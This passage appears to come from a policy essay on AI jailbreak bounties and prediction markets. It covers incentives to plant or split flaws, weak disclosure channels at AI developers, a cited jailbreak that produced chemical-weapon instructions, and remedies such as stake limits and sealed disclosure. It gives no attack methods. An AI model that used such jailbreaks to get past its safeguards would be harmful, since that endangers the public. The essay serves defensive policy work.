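The developer's bet also increases the reward for breaking Heron. An attacker could gain up to $1,204 at 30 percent and up to $2,303 at 10 percent. The extra $1,099 is the amount the developer spent. A developer that staked $1 million on "survives" would in effect be offering a very large bounty, and outsiders could reasonably take its confidence seriously. They need to know who made the bet and how much it cost to distinguish such a stake from $1,099 spent on publicity.

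Guido suggested that someone, such as a rival, could cause panic at a bank and influence its security policy by betting heavily that it would suffer a break-in. Shostack answered that a person who can afford such a bet may know something useful. He also suggested that regulators could require banks to trade in such a market, since a bank that understood its own security should make money and one that did not should perhaps hold more capital.

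Suspicion of manipulation can make a market less useful even when the suspicion is unfounded. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which managers could use market prices to make decisions. When manipulators were present, the managers made too little use of the information in the prices. When the managers wrongly suspected manipulation, they trusted the market less and chose worse policies. An official who knew that Heron's developer was allowed to trade might also suspect manipulation and ignore an accurate price.

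### How people exploit bounties

A bounty avoids some of these problems because it pays only for a report. But the easiest way to produce a report may be to create the flaw. Ozment worried that employees might plant a flaw for an outside partner to find. In ordinary software, the company can usually check who wrote the faulty line, but a classifier's weakness comes from its training as a whole, so a deliberate gap may look just like an honest oversight. With rewards at $50,000, an engineer and a partner could each make $25,000 from one gap. A developer could reduce the risk by having a second team review each change and by checking whether one outsider keeps finding flaws in one engineer's work.

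A finder can also split a single flaw into several reports. If a bounty paid $5,000 for each of the 63 universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI's random search found for Grok 4.5, it would cost $315,000, perhaps for only a few distinct ideas. Counting reports would likewise overstate the safeguard's weakness. The company can instead pay once for each underlying cause, but it then has to decide which reports share a cause, and it saves money whenever it decides that two do.

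AI tools let people write low-quality reports with almost no effort. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source project curl, closed its bounty at the end of January 2026 after it drew a large number of poor AI-written reports. For a similar reason, Google decided in October to stop accepting product flaws through its open-source bounty.

Suppose a tool writes a report for $1, one report in 100 is valid, and a valid one earns $500. Each report earns the sender $5 on average, so sending thousands is profitable. The company spends half an hour checking each one, at a cost of $50, or $5,000 for every valid report it receives. If it charged a $5 deposit and refunded it only for valid reports, the sender's average cost would rise to $5.95 per report, more than the report earns. A careful researcher whose reports are valid half the time would lose an average of only $2.50 per report in deposits.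 Some newcomers would still refuse to pay a deposit to a company that might reject their reports unfairly. Betting markets discourage uninformed claims without a deposit, because people who buy "broken" without knowing anything lose money on average.

Companies that buy flaws and resell the information have a different temptation, which is to leak the flaws. A leak harms people who haven't subscribed, and so makes a subscription more valuable. In *Market for Software Vulnerabilities? Think Again*, Kannan and Telang (2005) modelled a firm that pays finders and sells early warnings to subscribers, and compared it with a public centre that accepts reports but pays nothing. In their model, the unregulated firm almost always left society worse off than the centre did. A firm that could not leak did better, and under certain conditions it beat the centre. A publicly funded body always did better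 than the firm.

A company that bought jailbreaks and sold warnings to AI developers would have the same reason to leak. If it could also bet, it would profit again by buying "broken" before the leak.

### Researchers with nowhere to report

Many people who find a jailbreak would rather report it than sell it or bet on it, but often they can't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and says that even with those contacts, companies dispute the severity of findings and decide for themselves when to fix the problems.

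In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. Google directs users to feedback buttons in its products, but the buttons do not let users describe a jailbreak method, and Google does not guarantee a response.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is part of the explanation. A company that acknowledges a report creates a record that could help a victim prove negligence. Researchers have legal worries too, because testing a model for harmful answers breaks most developers' terms of use, and the promises not to sue that protect other security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

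Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether the confidentiality terms of existing bounties allow someone who reports a jailbreak to one company to warn others whose models it also works on. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 explicitly allows such warnings. It is open to anyone and requires no confidentiality agreement, but it pays nothing. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical and other such weapons remains closed.

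These gaps make forecasts based on reported jailbreaks unreliable. A developer with no working channel for reports will receive almost none, whether its safeguard is strong or weak. A betting market could pay people the bounties exclude, and its judge could pass their methods on to the developer. But it would also pay people who publish a jailbreak in frustration, unless its rules required them to report it privately.

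Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreaks all year, grade them on a common scale, warn every affected company and let the finder publish after a fixed period. University researchers took a step towards this in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT's long-established coordination centre for software flaws.

Kesan and Hayes, in *Bugs in the Market*, had earlier proposed a non-profit clearinghouse for buying and selling software flaws. Sellers have to describe a flaw to prove its value, but once they have, the buyer no longer needs to pay. This is an old problem with trading information, and a trusted intermediary can solve it by checking the flaw without giving it away. Kesan and Hayes also proposed qualified legal immunity for researchers who used the clearinghouse. They thought better rewards for legal sales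 would work better than harsher punishment, because illegal sellers can add the extra risk to their prices.

### Paying only for violations

Bounties may fail for another reason even if everybody reports honestly. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a proposed system in which governments license private regulators to check AI companies. Each regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection methods, and the companies see its choice before deciding whether to develop AI safely.

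Under the paper's "bounty incentive", the government pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. In the basic model, a good regulator's investment costs it 1 unit of profit. If companies behave safely whenever they see a good regulator, that regulator catches nobody, earns no bounty and ends up with −1. A careless regulator spends nothing and, in this model, detects nothing, so it ends up with 0. Regulators therefore learn not to invest, and companies go back to being unsafe.

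A larger bounty doesn't help, because the good regulator still has nobody to catch. Under the alternative, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, the government pays every regulator 1.2 units but takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. When companies adapt to the regulator they face, the good regulator now ends up with 0.2 units and the careless one still with 0, so investment pays. In simulations, many regulators became good ones, but not all.

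The scheme works only if the government discovers in some other way which unsafe companies the regulators missed. The model also assumes that companies can see how hard a regulator is looking, which an AI developer facing thousands of anonymous testers may not be able to do. But any programme that pays only for breaks has the same basic problem. As a safeguard improves, skilled testers earn less and leave, just when the developer needs them to keep checking new versions. A developer could instead pay a team a regular fee and reclaim part of it if somebody else finds a jailbreak the team should have found.

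A bet on "survives" resembles this arrangement, because it pays a tester while the safeguard holds and costs the tester money if someone else exposes a break. Its one serious defect is that a tester who holds "survives" and then finds a jailbreak loses money by reporting it, whereas a regulator keeps its vigilant payment when it catches a company. The tester can avoid the loss by selling "survives" and buying "broken" before reporting the jailbreak, if the rules allow it and the market is large enough.

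### Remedies and what they cost

Most ways of making a betting market safer also make its price less informative. The simplest is to limit how much each person can stake. Suppose the limit is $1,000, b is $10,000 and "broken" trades at 10 percent. Someone with a working jailbreak can then gain about $6,200, which is too little to pay for a $20,000 attack. But their purchase raises the price only to 19 percent, when it should be close to 100. The limit also fails if people can open several accounts, since 13 accounts would bring the combined gain above $20,000. The sponsor would therefore have to check identities, and would lose traders who insist on anonymity.

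It could go further and admit only vetted traders, who would sign an agreement not to attack real users or publish methods. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) examined closed markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. These markets had few traders, weak incentives and participants who may have had ulterior motives, but they still improved on the companies' expert forecasts, reducing the average squared error by up to 25 percent. Google's markets showed some optimism.

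A closed market on Heron would face a harder problem, because the people with the most valuable knowledge may fail the vetting or refuse it. Suppose ten people are capable of finding a universal jailbreak and two of them have found one. If the sponsor admits three of the ten without knowing who has succeeded, the market has a 53 percent chance of including at least one of the two.

Sealed disclosure would require anyone with a working jailbreak to give it to the judge before buying "broken", and the judge would refuse to pay a finder who traded first. The judge could pass the method to the developer immediately, so a finder couldn't profit by leaving a safeguard vulnerable while waiting for a better price. A finder might still ask a friend to place the bet, which is hard to prevent without vetting the friend too.

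The price would then rise only after the judge had the method, so the developer would learn nothing from it beyond what a bounty report would have provided. The rule could also discourage people with unfinished methods from betting. Suppose a tester has a method that answers five of eight questions and sees a 60 percent chance of completing it, while the market price is 20 percent. If the tester must hand over the method to bet, they may stay out, and the price will remain at 20 percent. A rule that covered only finished jailbreaks would let the tester bet on this information, but it would also give people a reason to stop just short of finishing until they had placed their bets.

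Another option is to change what the contract pays for. Kesan and Hayes proposed contracts on the market price of a whole severity class of software flaws. Each unit would be worth a thousandth of the price of one flaw, so a unit at $80 would imply that a serious flaw sells for $80,000. One new flaw in one product would hardly affect that price, so a trader would gain little by finding or planting it. For the same reason, the price would be almost no use for judging Heron's own safety.

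Finally, the sponsor could delay publishing prices. A 30-day delay would give the developer time to respond to a sudden jump before criminals saw it. But traders need to know the current price, so the delay would work only in a closed market whose members kept the price secret. Outsiders would also get the forecast too late for some of the most important decisions. Fable 5 was available for three days before the US government acted, and a customer relying on 30-day-old prices would have had no forecast until more than a week after the model had returned.
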